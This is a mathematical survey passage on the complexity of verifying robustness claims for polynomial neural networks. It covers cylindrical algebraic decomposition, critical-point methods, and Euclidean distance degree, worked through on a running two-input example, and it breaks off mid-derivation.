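| 1 | 26,795 | 65,536 |

If the starting degree is 4, which corresponds to two squared layers, the last degree could reach about 4.3 billion. For m polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition with Equational Constraints* (2019) gives an amount of computation of order (2dm)^(2^O(n)), where O(n) is at most a constant times n. Free variables count as much as quantified ones, according to *The DEWCAD Project* (2021), so leaving a radius or a weight open takes a lot of computation.

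In two variables there is only one projection, and the number of cells grows slowly. Suppose a single polynomial has degree D and its coefficient of x2^D is a nonzero constant. Its discriminant then has at most D(D − 1) roots and each stack has at most 2D + 1 cells, so there are at most 4D^3 − 2D^2 + 1 cells in total. For D = 2 this limit is 25, and the example has 17 cells.

Part of the growth comes from roots that do not correspond to common solutions of the original polynomials. Davenport considers three polynomials f1, f2 and f3 in x, y and z, with degree d in each variable. Eliminating z and then y by resultants leaves a polynomial in x of degree 8d^4. For large d, this exceeds the 27d^3 isolated common solutions that Bézout's theorem allows at most. The additional roots are values of x for which, at some y, f1 and f2 share one root z and f1 and f3 share a different one. In general,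 a CAD needs these values too, because the arrangement of the projected curves changes there.

### What the lower bounds prove

Davenport and Heintz (1988) proved that quantifier elimination sometimes requires doubly exponential output. Their proof uses a trick of Heintz's for applying a relation twice while writing it only once. REMIS's *The Davenport-Heintz Example* has a small instance:

there is a c such that for all a, b: ((a = d and b = c) or (a = c and b = 1)) implies a^2 = b.

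The formula implies that d^2 = c and c^2 = 1, and hence d^4 = 1, although squaring appears in it only once. Applying the trick again to the result doubles the number of squarings, so k uses give 2^k squarings, while the formula grows only by a fixed amount each time.

An equation like d^4 = 1 has no more than two real solutions, however high the power. Davenport and Heintz therefore worked with complex numbers, written as pairs of real numbers, and started from the fourth power. *On the Brown–Davenport construction* (Davenport, 2025) states that their formula has 6k + 2 variables and that its solutions are 2^(2^(k+1)) isolated points. Any CAD needs a separate cell for each point. Their theorem also covers algorithms that do not use CAD, because every quantifier-free formula equivalent to theirs is doubly exponentially long.

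Brown and Davenport (2007) showed that the number of solutions can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables even when every polynomial in the formula is linear. They replaced the fourth power with the tent map, which sends x to 2x if x ≤ 1/2 and to 2 − 2x otherwise. Each time the map is applied, the number of inputs with output 1/2 doubles. After k uses of Heintz's trick, the formula has 3k + 2 variables and 2^(2^k) solutions, all of them rational. For k = 5, there are 17 variables and more than four billion solutions.

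Davenport's 2025 variant of the construction raises the lower bound to roughly 2^(2^(0.4n)), where n is the number of variables. This is still well below the best known upper bound for CAD, which grows like 2^(2^n) if one ignores the other parameters. For ten variables, the first expression equals 65,536 and the second is about 1.8 × 10^308.

The hard formulas all alternate between "there is" and "for all", and the number of alternations grows with the number of variables. *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* points out that the lower bound therefore does not rule out much faster algorithms when the number of alternations is fixed. Robustness, margins and monotonicity involve no alternation. CAD does not benefit from this, because its cells depend on the polynomials and the order of the variables, not on the quantifiers. If one changes every "for all" in Brown and Davenport's formula to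 "there is", a CAD in the same variable order still has more than 2^(2^k) cells. A purely existential formula permits other orders, but Brown and Davenport also found inputs for which every order produces doubly exponentially many cells.

### Smaller projections, equations and variable order

Collins's original projection also includes subresultants to deal with polynomials that vanish identically above some points. Davenport estimates that these make the number of polynomials grow like m^(3^n). McCallum's projection omits the subresultants and reduces the number to about m^(2^n), but the method can fail if a polynomial vanishes identically above a cell. This can first happen with three variables. For example, x1x3 − x2 is zero for every x3 when x1 = x2 = 0.

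Lazard proposed a remedy in 1994, and McCallum, Parusiński and Paunescu proved it correct in 2019. The algorithm substitutes the sample coordinates one at a time and divides out any factor that would make the polynomial vanish. In this example, substituting x1 = 0 leaves −x2. Dividing by x2 gives −1, so the polynomial contributes no roots above that point. Lazard's projection also includes the trailing coefficients, which can create unnecessary cells in small cases. The trailing coefficient of B is −2x1(4x1 + 3), and its roots, 0 and −3/4, would raise the number of cells from 17 to 37.

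The running example needs at least 17 cells in this variable order, because the number of boundary points above x1 changes at both roots of the discriminant. In general, though, CAD algorithms produce unnecessary cells. *Further results on Minimal and Minimum Cylindrical Algebraic Decompositions* (Michel, Mathonet and Zénaïdi, 2026) gives an algorithm that merges cells until no more can be merged. In one or two dimensions, the result is always the unique coarsest decomposition. The paper also shows that in three or more dimensions, some sets have several different decompositions that no merging can simplify.

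Equations also reduce the computation. If a formula requires f = 0 and other conditions, the first projection needs only the resultants of f with the other polynomials, because the behaviour of those polynomials away from f = 0 is irrelevant. With c equations, n − c replaces n in the double exponent of Davenport's estimate for the number of polynomials. This reduction requires that no polynomial vanishes identically above a cell.

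The disc claim can be put into this form. Since the unit disc is connected and B is negative at its centre, the claim is true exactly if no point of the disc satisfies B = 0. The projection can then leave out the discriminant of C, and only the six boundary cells of the original 17 need to be tested, which avoids a decomposition into 45 cells. C is positive at a sample point of each of the six, so the boundary does not meet the disc.

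The order of the variables can matter even more. Eliminating x1 from B first gives the discriminant 4(25x2^2 − 10x2 + 9), which has no real root. Every horizontal line crosses the decision boundary exactly twice, so the plane needs only five cells. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one order gives 57 cells and the other gives three. Their program first eliminates the variable with the lowest total degree across the polynomials, which is the right choice there. This rule does not help with B, because both variables have degree 2. Quantifiers also restrict the choice, since only neighbouring variables under the same type of quantifier can swap places.

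### One cell at a time

A full CAD describes regions that are irrelevant to the question. Several newer methods first try a point, and construct a cell only if the point fails. They use only the CAD projection polynomials that are relevant near the point.

In the running example, a program searching for a counterexample to the disc claim looks for a point with B ≥ 0 and C ≤ 0. It first tries x1 = 0. There C is positive for every x2, and this remains true until the discriminant of C vanishes at x1 = −1, so the program rules out all x1 > −1 at once. Similarly, testing x1 = −4 rules out all x1 < −3. At x1 = −2, the condition C ≤ 0 excludes all x2 below −1 or above 1, and B ≥ 0 excludes the interval from about −2.94 to 2.27. Together these exclude every x2, and the same reasoning applies for all x1 between −3 and −1. The remaining values, −3 and −1, take one test each. The search ends with 11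 overlapping cells instead of 45 and does not use the cuts at −0.746 and −0.054.

*Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (2020) introduced the method of cylindrical algebraic coverings. The method is mainly for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a logical formula. *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (Babatunde, England and Sadeghimanesh, 2026) gives an example with three linear inequalities in which four cells replace a 43-cell CAD.

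An older method, NLSAT, searches for real values and through the formula's Boolean structure together, and records each excluded cell as a new logical condition. Non-uniform CAD (NuCAD) divides space into non-overlapping cells that need to line up in stacks only locally. Nalbach and Ábrahám (2025) produced its first complete implementation in *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination*. In their experiments, coverings were faster at checking satisfiability, while NuCAD was competitive at quantifier elimination. They caution that the available test problems with quantifiers are not varied enough to settle which method is better.

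Much recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for each cell. In *More is Less*, Promies, Nalbach and colleagues (2025) add a simple linear boundary x_j = c between the sample point and a cell wall of high degree. Computing a resultant with this linear polynomial only requires substituting c for x_j, but the cell becomes smaller. With no limit on these boundaries, the solver can keep cutting off thinner and thinner slices and never finish, so they restrict how often it can add one. They tested 1,684 standard problems on which their solver needs such cells, with a limit of one minute each. Their best variant solved 58 more problems than the original method, 30 with a solution and 28 without. Applying the same idea to coverings made no significant difference.

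Nalbach, Michel and colleagues weaken delineability so that a root may pass through infinity, which makes some of the leading coefficients unnecessary. When a covering shows that a set of constraints has no solution, the solver can rule out more of the remaining search if it knows the smallest group of constraints that already conflict. Babatunde and colleagues found that group with two simple reduction rules in 95.5% of 2,851 distinct cases, and linear programming solved each of the others in under a millisecond. They have not yet built the method into a solver, so its effect on total running time is unknown.

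These methods reduce the computation typically needed, but Babatunde and colleagues state that all the CAD-based methods in SMT solvers are still doubly exponential in the worst case. A single cell in n variables can still require n − 1 successive projections, and Promies and colleagues put the worst-case degree of the repeated resultants at d^(2^n). Their linear boundaries avoid some resultants, but delineability still requires discriminants, which are themselves resultants, so the growth in degree remains.

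## Critical-point methods

Critical-point methods decide whether a semialgebraic set is empty by computing a finite list of points, with at least one from each of the set's connected components. The list is empty only if the set is empty. The methods run in singly exponential time and do not need to decompose the set into cells. They can be used to decide whether a universal claim about a network has a counterexample.

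*Symbolic Computation with Symmetric Polynomials in Real Algebraic Geometry* (Riener and Vu, 2025) describes the basic version, which applies to a bounded, smooth set defined by polynomial equations. For a single equation f = 0, smooth means that the gradient of f is nonzero at every point of the set. On each component, the coordinate x1 takes its largest and smallest values at critical points, where it is stationary. The critical points satisfy a system of polynomial equations that has only finitely many solutions if the coordinates are suitably chosen. On a circle, for example, the method returns the leftmost and rightmost points.

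A method that returns a point from every component cannot avoid exponential growth, because a network can have exponentially many separate decision regions. Suppose a network with n inputs and two squared hidden layers of width n has the score difference

(x1^2 − 1)^2 + … + (xn^2 − 1)^2 − 1/2.

This polynomial is negative at all 2^n points with coordinates 1 or −1. It is positive wherever some coordinate is zero, so no path between two of these points stays in the negative region. With 20 inputs, the negative region has more than a million components. An upper bound in *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* implies that a polynomial of degree D in n variables has at most (cD)^n connected positive and negative regions, for some constant c. A singly exponential running time therefore matches the size of the output.

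### Finding the largest value on a disc

To decide whether the example network keeps class c' on the unit disc around (−2, 0), one can compute the largest value of B there. If B takes this value inside the disc, both of its partial derivatives are zero at that point:

−16x1 − 2x2 − 6 = 0 and −2x1 + 6x2 − 2 = 0.

The only solution is (−2/5, 1/5), which is about 1.61 away from the centre and so outside the disc. The largest value must therefore occur on the circle. There the gradient of B is parallel to the gradient of the circle's equation, a condition due to Lagrange. With t = x1 + 2, the two equations are

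t^2 + x2^2 = 1 and t^2 − 11t·x2 − x2^2 − t + 13x2 = 0.

Computer algebra software often solves such systems with a Gröbner basis, another set of equations with the same solutions, chosen so that dividing any polynomial by it leaves a unique remainder. If the system has δ complex solutions, counted with multiplicity, the remainders form a vector space of dimension δ. Multiplication by a linear function of the variables then becomes a δ × δ matrix whose eigenvalues are the values of that function at the solutions, so the system can be solved with linear algebra.

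The usual form for the answer is a rational parametrisation, which expresses all the solutions through the roots of one polynomial in one variable. Berthomieu, Gillot and Safey El Din (2026), in *Computing points in connected components defined by a real inequation*, define it as a list of polynomials w, v1, …, vn in a variable t, where w has no repeated root. The solutions are the points

(v1(t)/w'(t), …, vn(t)/w'(t)) with w(t) = 0.

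The variable t stands for a linear function that takes a different value at each solution. Any denominator that shares no root with w would work, but w' makes it possible to control the length of the coefficients. For the circle, a convenient choice is

w(t) = (t − 1)(125t^3 − 165t^2 − 120t + 168),

x1 = t − 2 and x2 = (1 − t)(1 + 2t)/(13 − 11t).

Real solutions correspond exactly to real roots of w, which Sturm's method can count and isolate. Here w has two real roots, t = 1 and one between −1 and −0.99. The other two solutions are not real, so they do not affect the answer.

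The last step is to find the sign of B at each real solution. For an irrational root, the Sturm–Tarski theorem gives the sign without rounding. At t = 1 the point is (−1, 0), where B = −2. At the other root it is roughly (−2.997, −0.083), where B is about −54.2. The largest value of B on the disc is therefore −2, so the claim is true, and class c' leads by at least 2 everywhere on the disc.

### Counting the candidates

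The same calculation works for a polynomial of degree D on a ball in n dimensions. Inside the ball, the critical equations are n equations of degree D − 1, so by Bézout's theorem they have at most (D − 1)^n isolated solutions. For the sphere, one can use a formula that Nie and Ranestad (2008), in *Algebraic Degree of Polynomial Optimization*, proved for a polynomial of degree d0 subject to m equations of degrees d1, …, dm. If the critical points are finite in number, there are at most

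d1 · … · dm · S,

where S is the sum of all products of n − m factors taken, with repetition, from d0 − 1, d1 − 1, …, dm − 1. The bound is exact for generic polynomials. A sphere is one equation of degree 2, which gives

2(1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)^2 + … + (D − 1)^(n−1)).

The running example has one candidate from the interior equations and four from the circle, which is the maximum. The table gives the maximum total for the ball and its sphere.

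| Degree D | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one squared layer) | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 (two squared layers) | 17 | 485 | 118,097 |
| 8 (three squared layers) | 65 | 22,409 | 376,633,665 |

For two quadratic polynomials in five variables, the CAD bounds given earlier allow 26,795 polynomials of degree 65,536 in the last variable. With the critical-point method, the same problem has at most 11 candidates.

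For D = 2 the total is 2n + 1, which grows linearly in n. A network with one squared layer and 784 inputs therefore has at most 1,569 candidates on a ball. With two squared layers, the interior equations alone can have 3^784 solutions, a number with 375 digits.

The bound on the number of critical points also depends on the shape of the region. On a box, the largest value can lie in the interior or on a face of any dimension, down to the corners. Each face needs its own critical equations, and adding the bounds for the interior and all the faces gives at most (D + 1)^n critical points. For a quadratic score difference with ten inputs, the bound is 59,049 on a box and 21 on a ball.

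These counts assume that the critical points are isolated, and for many networks they are not. Suppose the last hidden layer has squared activations, so that the score difference is

f = c1q1^2 + … + cmqm^2 + c0,

where each q is a polynomial computed by the earlier layers. Its gradient is 2(c1q1∇q1 + … + cmqm∇qm), which vanishes wherever all the q's are zero. If m is smaller than the number of inputs, this usually happens at infinitely many complex points. A network that narrows towards its output therefore tends to have infinitely many critical points, and a method that expects finitely many has to perturb the problem or use a different function.

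### Infinitesimals

Unbounded sets cause another difficulty. On each branch of the example's decision boundary, x2 takes every real value, so it has no maximum or minimum. The critical equations for x2 have no real solution, even though the boundary is not empty.

*Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* explains how to avoid this with an infinitesimal, a positive quantity ε smaller than every positive real number. A computer handles ε as a symbol, and a nonzero polynomial in ε is positive if the coefficient of its lowest power is positive. The method adds a variable x_(n+1) and intersects the set with a sphere of radius 1/ε in the larger space. The new set is bounded, and taking a point from each of its components and dropping the extra coordinate gives at least one point in every component of the original set. In the example, each branch of the hyperbola becomes a closed loop, whose highest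 and lowest points lie at distance 1/ε from the origin.

Singular points need a second infinitesimal, ζ. They arise even for simple sets, because these algorithms combine several equations into one by adding their squares, and a sum of squares has zero gradient wherever it is zero. The unit circle written as

(x1^2 + x2^2 − 1)^2 = 0

is an example. Replacing 0 by ζ^2 gives two smooth circles, with radii √(1 − ζ) and √(1 + ζ). Their leftmost and rightmost points are critical points of x1. Setting ζ to zero in the coordinates of these points gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which lie on the original circle.

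The general construction replaces a polynomial Q by (1 − ζ)Q + ζG, where G is a fixed polynomial of slightly higher, even degree. If the set Q = 0 is bounded, the new set is bounded and smooth and lies infinitesimally close to it. Its critical equations are finite in number of solutions and already form a Gröbner basis, so the algorithm can skip the step of computing one. The perturbation may change the shape of the set. The survey's example is the surface

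x2^2 − x1^2 + x1^4 + x2^4 + x3^4 = 0,

which is connected but has a singular point at the origin. The perturbed surface has three components. This does no harm, because the limits of its critical points still include a point from every component of the original.

Infinitesimals make these algorithms deterministic, since the coordinates need not be chosen at random, and allow them to handle sets of any dimension with any kind of singularity.

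### The role of polynomials, degree and quantifiers

Dima Grigoriev and Nicolai Vorobjov pioneered the method in 1988. In their bound the exponent grew with the square of the number of variables, and James Renegar reduced it to a multiple of the number of variables. Saugata Basu, Richard Pollack and Marie-Françoise Roy then separated the role of the number of polynomials, s, from that of their degree. Their algorithm samples every combination of signs that the polynomials can take, and the survey gives its cost as

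s^n · D^(O(n))

arithmetic operations. Computing the signs of all s polynomials at the sample points multiplies this by s. If the points must also satisfy an equation whose real solutions form a set of dimension k, then k replaces n in the exponent of s, but not in that of D.

After a small perturbation, at most n of the polynomials can be zero at the same point, so the algorithm only needs systems that set at most n polynomials to zero. The number of ways to choose these polynomials grows like s^n, which gives the exponent of s.

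For robustness, s can stay small regardless of the number of classes. A counterexample for a network with ten classes is an input in the ball at which at least one of the nine rival classes ties or wins. One can split the search for a counterexample into nine problems, each with one score difference and the polynomial that defines the ball.

Quantifiers have a larger effect. Suppose a sentence has alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is", with n1, n2, …, nω variables in the blocks. The bound is then

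s^((n1+1)(n2+1)…(nω+1)) · D^(O(n1)·O(n2)·…·O(nω)).

Claims without quantifier alternation, such as robustness, have a single block. The earlier sentence that every input in the box is within distance 2 of an input with class c has two blocks of n variables each, so the exponents grow like n^2. Free variables act like one more block. If every block has only one variable, the exponent of D is a product of n constants, so the bound is doubly exponential, as the lower bound of Davenport and Heintz requires.

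These are still the best proven worst-case bounds for deterministic algorithms, but no one has turned the algorithms into useful software. The notation D^(O(n)) omits a constant factor in the exponent. For D = 4 and n = 5, D^n is 1,024, but D^(3n) is about a billion and D^(5n) is about 10^15. Berthomieu and colleagues attribute the size of this constant to the infinitesimals. Every number in the calculation becomes a polynomial or fraction in ε and ζ, so even adding two numbers or comparing their signs can take many steps. Basu's survey also calls the final passage to the limit cumbersome.

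The perturbation also raises the degree. The survey's explicit estimates for this algorithm replace D with d' = max(2D + 2, 6) and contain the number d'(d' − 1)^(n−1), the Bézout bound for critical equations of degree d'. For D = 4 and n = 5, this bound is 65,610, whereas the critical equations of the original polynomial have at most 4 · 3^4 = 324 solutions. In addition, the perturbation adds the same high-degree terms to every polynomial, so the algorithm cannot benefit from special structure in the network.

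### Random coordinates and polar varieties

Newer algorithms change the coordinates at random and leave the polynomial as it is. The hyperbola x1x2 = 1 shows why this helps. On it, x1 takes every value except zero and has no critical point. The line x1 = 1 meets only one of the two branches, so neither critical points nor a slice at a fixed value of x1 is certain to find both. Suppose the coordinate is instead u = x1 + cx2 with c ≠ 0. If c is positive, u has one critical point on each branch. If c is negative, u takes every real value on each branch, so every line on which u is constant meets both. The method therefore fails only when c = 0, which a random choice almost never gives.

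In higher dimensions, the algorithms use polar varieties. The i-th polar variety, as recent papers number them, is the set of critical points of the projection onto the first i coordinates. On a sphere in three dimensions, the projection onto the (x1, x2)-plane is critical along the equator, which is the outline of the sphere seen from above. The projection onto the x1-axis is critical at only two points, both on the equator. Each polar variety contains the previous one, and the smallest is finite if the coordinates are generic.

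*Polar Varieties and Efficient Real Elimination*, by Bank, Giusti and colleagues, proves that for a smooth, bounded real set in generic coordinates, every real polar variety contains a point of every component of the set. It also gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the largest degree among the polar varieties and the sets defined by the first few equations. This degree is at most p^(n−p) · d^n for p equations of degree at most d in n variables, and it can be much smaller for special equations. *Critical Point Computations on Smooth Varieties*, by Safey El Din and Spaenlehauer (2016), bounds the number of critical points of a polynomial in terms of its degree and the degrees of the polar varieties, and gives an algorithm that takes time roughly quadratic in this bound.

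The running time of Bank and colleagues' algorithm grows only linearly with the length of a program that evaluates the equations using additions and multiplications. This suits neural networks, because a forward pass is already such a program, and its length is proportional to the number of weights even if the expanded polynomial would have billions of coefficients. By a theorem of Baur and Strassen, a program at most three times as long computes the polynomial together with all its partial derivatives, for the same reason that backpropagation takes little computation. The critical equations therefore never need to be expanded, but the number of their solutions remains the obstacle.

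For unbounded sets, Mohab Safey El Din and Éric Schost combined critical points with slices. Their algorithm computes the critical points of x1, fixes x1 at some value, computes the critical points of x2 on that slice, and continues until no dimensions are left. In generic coordinates, each component either has a critical point of x1 or meets every slice.

With several equations, the condition for a critical point involves Lagrange multipliers, extra variables that appear only linearly. *On the Complexity of Computing Critical Points with Gröbner Bases* (2013) describes the resulting systems, in which the original variables and the multipliers have separate degrees. Elliott, Giesbrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Refined bit complexity for the computation of at least one point per connected component*, used this structure to lower the proven cost of sampling the solutions of p equations of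 degree at most d. The exponential part of the bound had been d^(3n+2p+1), and for d > 2 they reduced it to

d^(2p) · (d − 1)^(2(n−p)),

multiplied by binomial coefficients in n and by smaller factors. They assume that the equations define a smooth set of dimension n − p, over the complex numbers as well as the reals.

This result can decide robustness on a ball. If the decision boundary enters the ball, it either crosses the sphere or has a whole component inside, so the method samples the boundary and then its intersection with the sphere. In the running example, the boundary has no real intersection with the unit circle around (−2, 0). The critical points of x1 on the boundary's two branches are about 1.26 and 1.97 from the centre, so neither branch lies inside the disc, and the robustness claim is again true.

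For a network with one squared layer, the boundary and the sphere are both quadratic, so d = 2 and p = 2. Elliott and colleagues' bound is then a polynomial in n of degree about 12. For 784 inputs, n^12 is more than 10^34, so a polynomial bound alone does not make the calculation practical.

### The algorithm of Berthomieu, Gillot and Safey El Din

In May 2026, Berthomieu and colleagues published a four-step algorithm that finds at least one point in every component of the set where a single polynomial f is not zero. If f is the score difference between two classes, these components are the network's decision regions.

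1. Choose a random change of coordinates, and write down the critical equations for the new first coordinate on f = 0.
2. Solve the equations by a rational parametrisation. Through each real critical point, draw a line that crosses f = 0 there, and isolate the other places where f is zero on this line.
3. Move a short distance along the line in both directions, stopping before the next zero. The two new points lie in the regions on either side of the boundary. If necessary, replace them with nearby points that have rational coordinates.
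4. Fix the first coordinate at a random value and repeat the steps with one variable fewer.

The running example is simple enough to follow without a change of coordinates. The critical points of x1 are the solutions of B = 0 and 6x2 − 2x1 − 2 = 0, which are approximately (−0.746, 0.085) and (−0.054, 0.315). The boundary is vertical at both points, so the horizontal line through each one crosses it. On each line, the next zero of B is about 0.72 away, so a step of 1/4 in either direction does not reach it. These steps give x1 ≈ −0.996 and −0.496 on one line and x1 ≈ −0.304 and 0.196 on the other. The network predicts c', c, c and c' at these four points, which cover all three of its decision regions. CAD needed 17 cells for the same polynomial.

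The proof that the method misses no region relies on smoothness. The sign of f changes across a smooth boundary, so each boundary point touches exactly one positive and one negative region. Stepping to both sides of a critical point therefore reaches every region next to it. Each component of a region's boundary is a whole component of the set f = 0. With generic coordinates, the first coordinate either has a critical point on this component or takes every real value there. In the second case, the first coordinate also takes every real value on the region, so the slice in step 4 meets the region.

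If a smooth decision boundary has at least one real point, both classes occur near that point. If it has none, every input gets the same class, and evaluating the network at any one input shows which.

The cost depends on the Bézout bound for the critical equations,

β = D(D − 1)^(n−1),

which comes from one equation of degree D and n − 1 equations of degree D − 1. Let τ be the length of the coefficients in bits, L the length of a program that evaluates f, and ε the failure probability that the user allows, here an ordinary number and not an infinitesimal. Up to logarithmic factors, computing the parametrisations takes

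n^2 · β^2 · (n·log(1/ε) + n^2 + τ + D) · (log(1/ε)·n^2·(L + nD + n^3) + D^3·β)

bit operations. For large β, the last term dominates and the cost is roughly cubic in β. Computing rational points raises it to roughly the fourth power, because their coordinates may need very many digits.

For D = 4, β is 324 with five inputs and 78,732 with ten, and β³ is about 34 million and 4.9 × 10^14. Each additional input multiplies β³ by 27. For D = 2, β stays at 2 for any number of inputs, so the bound is polynomial in n. An earlier approach introduces a variable z and samples the set zf = 1, and its bound of roughly D^(3n+6) is exponential in n even when D = 2. The new bound is also smaller if some partial derivatives have low degree, because the degree of each derivative then replaces D − 1 in the product.

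Smoothness is a real restriction for neural networks. The theorem requires that f and its gradient have no common zero, even at complex points. The running example satisfies this because its gradient vanishes only at (−2/5, 1/5), where B = 1. If the two output biases were equal, the constant 1 would disappear, and the decision boundary h1 = h2 would consist of two lines that cross at this point. A network with no biases fails the condition whenever D is at least 2, because every term of f has degree D, so f and its gradient are both zero at the origin. Networks with narrow last hidden layers and equal output biases usually fail too, because f vanishes at the infinitely many critical points described earlier.

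One remedy is to subtract a small constant from f. A polynomial has only finitely many values at its critical points, so all but finitely many constants give a smooth boundary. The answer then applies to a slightly shifted decision boundary, so it is adequate for a claim with a margin but may be wrong for an exact tie. Berthomieu and colleagues subtracted 2^(−32) from the singular polynomials in their tests, and they plan to remove the smoothness assumption in a second paper.

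## Counting critical points on a network's decision boundary

The algorithms described so far decide whether a network's prediction stays the same throughout a given ball. Computing the robustness radius, the distance from an input to the nearest point of the decision boundary, settles this for every ball centered at that input. Alexandr and colleagues find this radius by listing the boundary points where the distance to the input is stationary. They propose the number of these points, counted over the complex numbers, as a measure of how hard a network is to verify.

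### The nearest tie

Let ξ be an input that the network assigns to class c, and let B be the difference between the scores of c and a rival class. Suppose that x is the point nearest to ξ among those where B = 0, and that the gradient of B is not zero there. The segment from ξ to x then meets the set B = 0 at a right angle, so

x − ξ = λ∇B(x) and B(x) = 0

for some number λ. These are n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns, the coordinates of x and the multiplier λ. One finds all the solutions, discards those that are not real, and keeps the one nearest to ξ.

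With more than two classes, a tie between class c and a rival matters only where no third class scores higher. This condition adds an inequality and a multiplier for each third class. For each of these classes, either the multiplier is zero or the inequality holds with equality, so with ten classes there are 2^8 = 256 cases for each rival.

Alexandr and colleagues prove that one can leave these inequalities out. Let x* be the nearest point to ξ at which c ties with any rival, and suppose some third class scores higher than c at x*. At ξ that class scores lower than c, so the two must tie somewhere on the segment between ξ and x*. That tie is closer to ξ than x* is, which contradicts the choice of x*. Without the inequalities, the computed distance to a particular rival may be too small, but the smallest of these distances is correct. The proof assumes only continuous scores and a single top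 class at ξ, so it also covers ReLU networks.

### The radius in the running example

At the test input (−2, 0), the first condition becomes

x1 + 2 = λ(−16x1 − 2x2 − 6) and x2 = λ(−2x1 + 6x2 − 2).

Eliminating λ gives

x1^2 − 11x1x2 − x2^2 + 3x1 − 9x2 + 2 = 0.

Subtracting B, which is zero on the boundary, leaves a product of two linear factors:

(3x1 + x2 + 2)(3x1 − 4x2 + 1) = 0.

Every candidate therefore lies on one of two lines. On the line 3x1 + x2 + 2 = 0, B equals (5x1 + 4)^2, so the line touches the boundary at (−4/5, 2/5) and this point counts as two solutions. On the line 3x1 − 4x2 + 1 = 0, the boundary condition becomes 25x2^2 + 4x2 − 2 = 0, which has two real roots.

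| Candidate | Multiplicity | Distance from (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.832, −0.374) | 1 | 1.2265 |
| (−4/5, 2/5) | 2 | 1.2649 |
| (−0.048, 0.214) | 1 | 1.9636 |

The robustness radius is √(67 − 12√6)/5, or about 1.2265. Its square is the smaller root of 25s^2 − 134s + 145, so one can compare the radius with any rational number without rounding. This polynomial is positive at s = (6/5)^2 and negative at s = (5/4)^2, so the radius lies between 6/5 and 5/4. The network therefore keeps class c' on the disc of radius 6/5 but not on the disc of radius 5/4.

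Few systems factor so conveniently. Alexandr and colleagues solve theirs with homotopy continuation, which starts from a system G with known solutions and deforms it into the desired system F. The intermediate systems are

γ(1 − t)G + tF,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and γ is a random complex number. The program increases t in small steps. At each step it follows the tangent of every solution path and then corrects the result with Newton's method. For example, the three cube roots of 1 move to the roots of x^3 − 4x^2 + 8x − 8, which are 2 and 1 ± √3i. With probability one, the paths do not collide on the way, and every isolated solution lies at the end of some path. Numerical path tracking is not in itself a proof, but the theory explains why complex solutions matter here: the program has to follow them all to be sure of finding the real ones.

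### The Euclidean distance degree

In *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety*, Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues (2013) introduced the term Euclidean distance degree (ED degree) for the number of complex critical points of the squared distance from a generic point to an algebraic set, excluding the set's singular points. A line has ED degree 1, a circle has 2 (the points nearest to and farthest from the generic point), a parabola has 3, and an ellipse or hyperbola has 4.

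*On the Euclidean Distance Degree of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Graziani, 2026) uses the same term for a different problem. It considers all the functions that an architecture can compute and counts the critical points in the search for the one that best approximates a given function. That count concerns fitting a network, whereas Alexandr and colleagues fix the network and measure distances between inputs.

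The running example has ED degree 4, but the test input (−2, 0) has only three distinct critical points because it lies on the ED discriminant, the set of inputs for which two critical points coincide. For a plane curve, this set consists of the centres of the circles that fit the curve most closely at each of its points. The circle centred at (−2, 0) that passes through (−4/5, 2/5) has the same curvature as the decision boundary there.

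For this network, the discriminant is a curve of degree 6 that separates inputs with two real critical points from inputs with four. The double point splits into two real critical points when the test input moves to (−2.1, 0), and into two non-real ones when it moves to (−1.9, 0). The nearest boundary point stays close to (−0.832, −0.374) in both cases, and the robustness radius is about 1.32 in the first and 1.13 in the second.

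### Boundaries with cusps

The Lagrange equations can miss the nearest point if the gradient of B is zero there. Draisma and colleagues illustrate ED degree with the cardioid

(x1^2 + x2^2 + x1)^2 = x1^2 + x2^2,

a heart-shaped curve with a cusp at the origin. It has ED degree 3. A network with two squared layers can have this curve as its decision boundary, because such layers can compute any polynomial of degree 4 if they are wide enough.

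For the input (−1/3, 0), the nearest boundary point is the cusp, 1/3 away, and the prediction changes there. But the gradient is zero at the cusp, so the cusp does not solve the Lagrange equations. Their only real solution is (−2, 0), the point of the curve farthest from the input, at a distance of 5/3. The algorithm of Alexandr and colleagues solves only these equations, so it would report a radius five times too large.

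Avoiding this error requires also searching the points where B and its gradient are both zero. A generic output bias makes the boundary smooth, so the problem arises only with special weights. But simplifying a network to make it easier to verify produces such weights.

### One hidden layer

For a set defined by one equation of degree D in n variables, Draisma and colleagues show that the ED degree is at most

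D(1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)^2 + … + (D − 1)^(n−1)),

with equality for a generic equation. This is the formula of Nie and Ranestad from the previous section, applied to the squared distance on the set B = 0. It is always exactly one less than the maximum number of candidates for the largest value of B on a ball. Computing the exact radius therefore involves about as many candidates as checking a single ball.

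For a network with one hidden layer of width h, activation t^d and generic weights, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the ED degree is

d(1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)), where m = min(n, h).

If h is at least n, a sum of h generic d-th powers is general enough to reach the upper bound. If h is smaller than n, moving the input at right angles to all h weight vectors does not change the scores. The nearest boundary point therefore differs from the input only within the h-dimensional space that the weight vectors span, and the count is the same as for a network with h inputs. For example, with cubed activations and three inputs, two hidden units give 9 critical points and three give 21.

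Alexandr and colleagues conclude that difficulty grows exponentially with width, but the growth stops once the width m reaches the number of inputs. For squared activations, the ED degree is 2m, so it grows only linearly. A network with one squared layer, 784 inputs and ten hidden units, for example, has ED degree 20.

For squared activations, the whole problem reduces to one polynomial in one variable. Write B = x^T A x + b^T x + c0, where A is a symmetric matrix. The Lagrange condition is then linear in x:

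(I − 2λA)x = ξ + λb.

In coordinates along the eigenvectors of A, it splits into one equation per coordinate, with the solution

x_i = (ξ_i + λb_i)/(1 − 2λσ_i),

where σ_i is the i-th eigenvalue. Substituting this into B = 0 and clearing denominators leaves a polynomial in λ alone. Each distinct non-zero eigenvalue contributes a factor (1 − 2λσ)^2 to the common denominator, which explains why the degree grows by two per eigenvalue. In the running example, the polynomial is, up to a constant,

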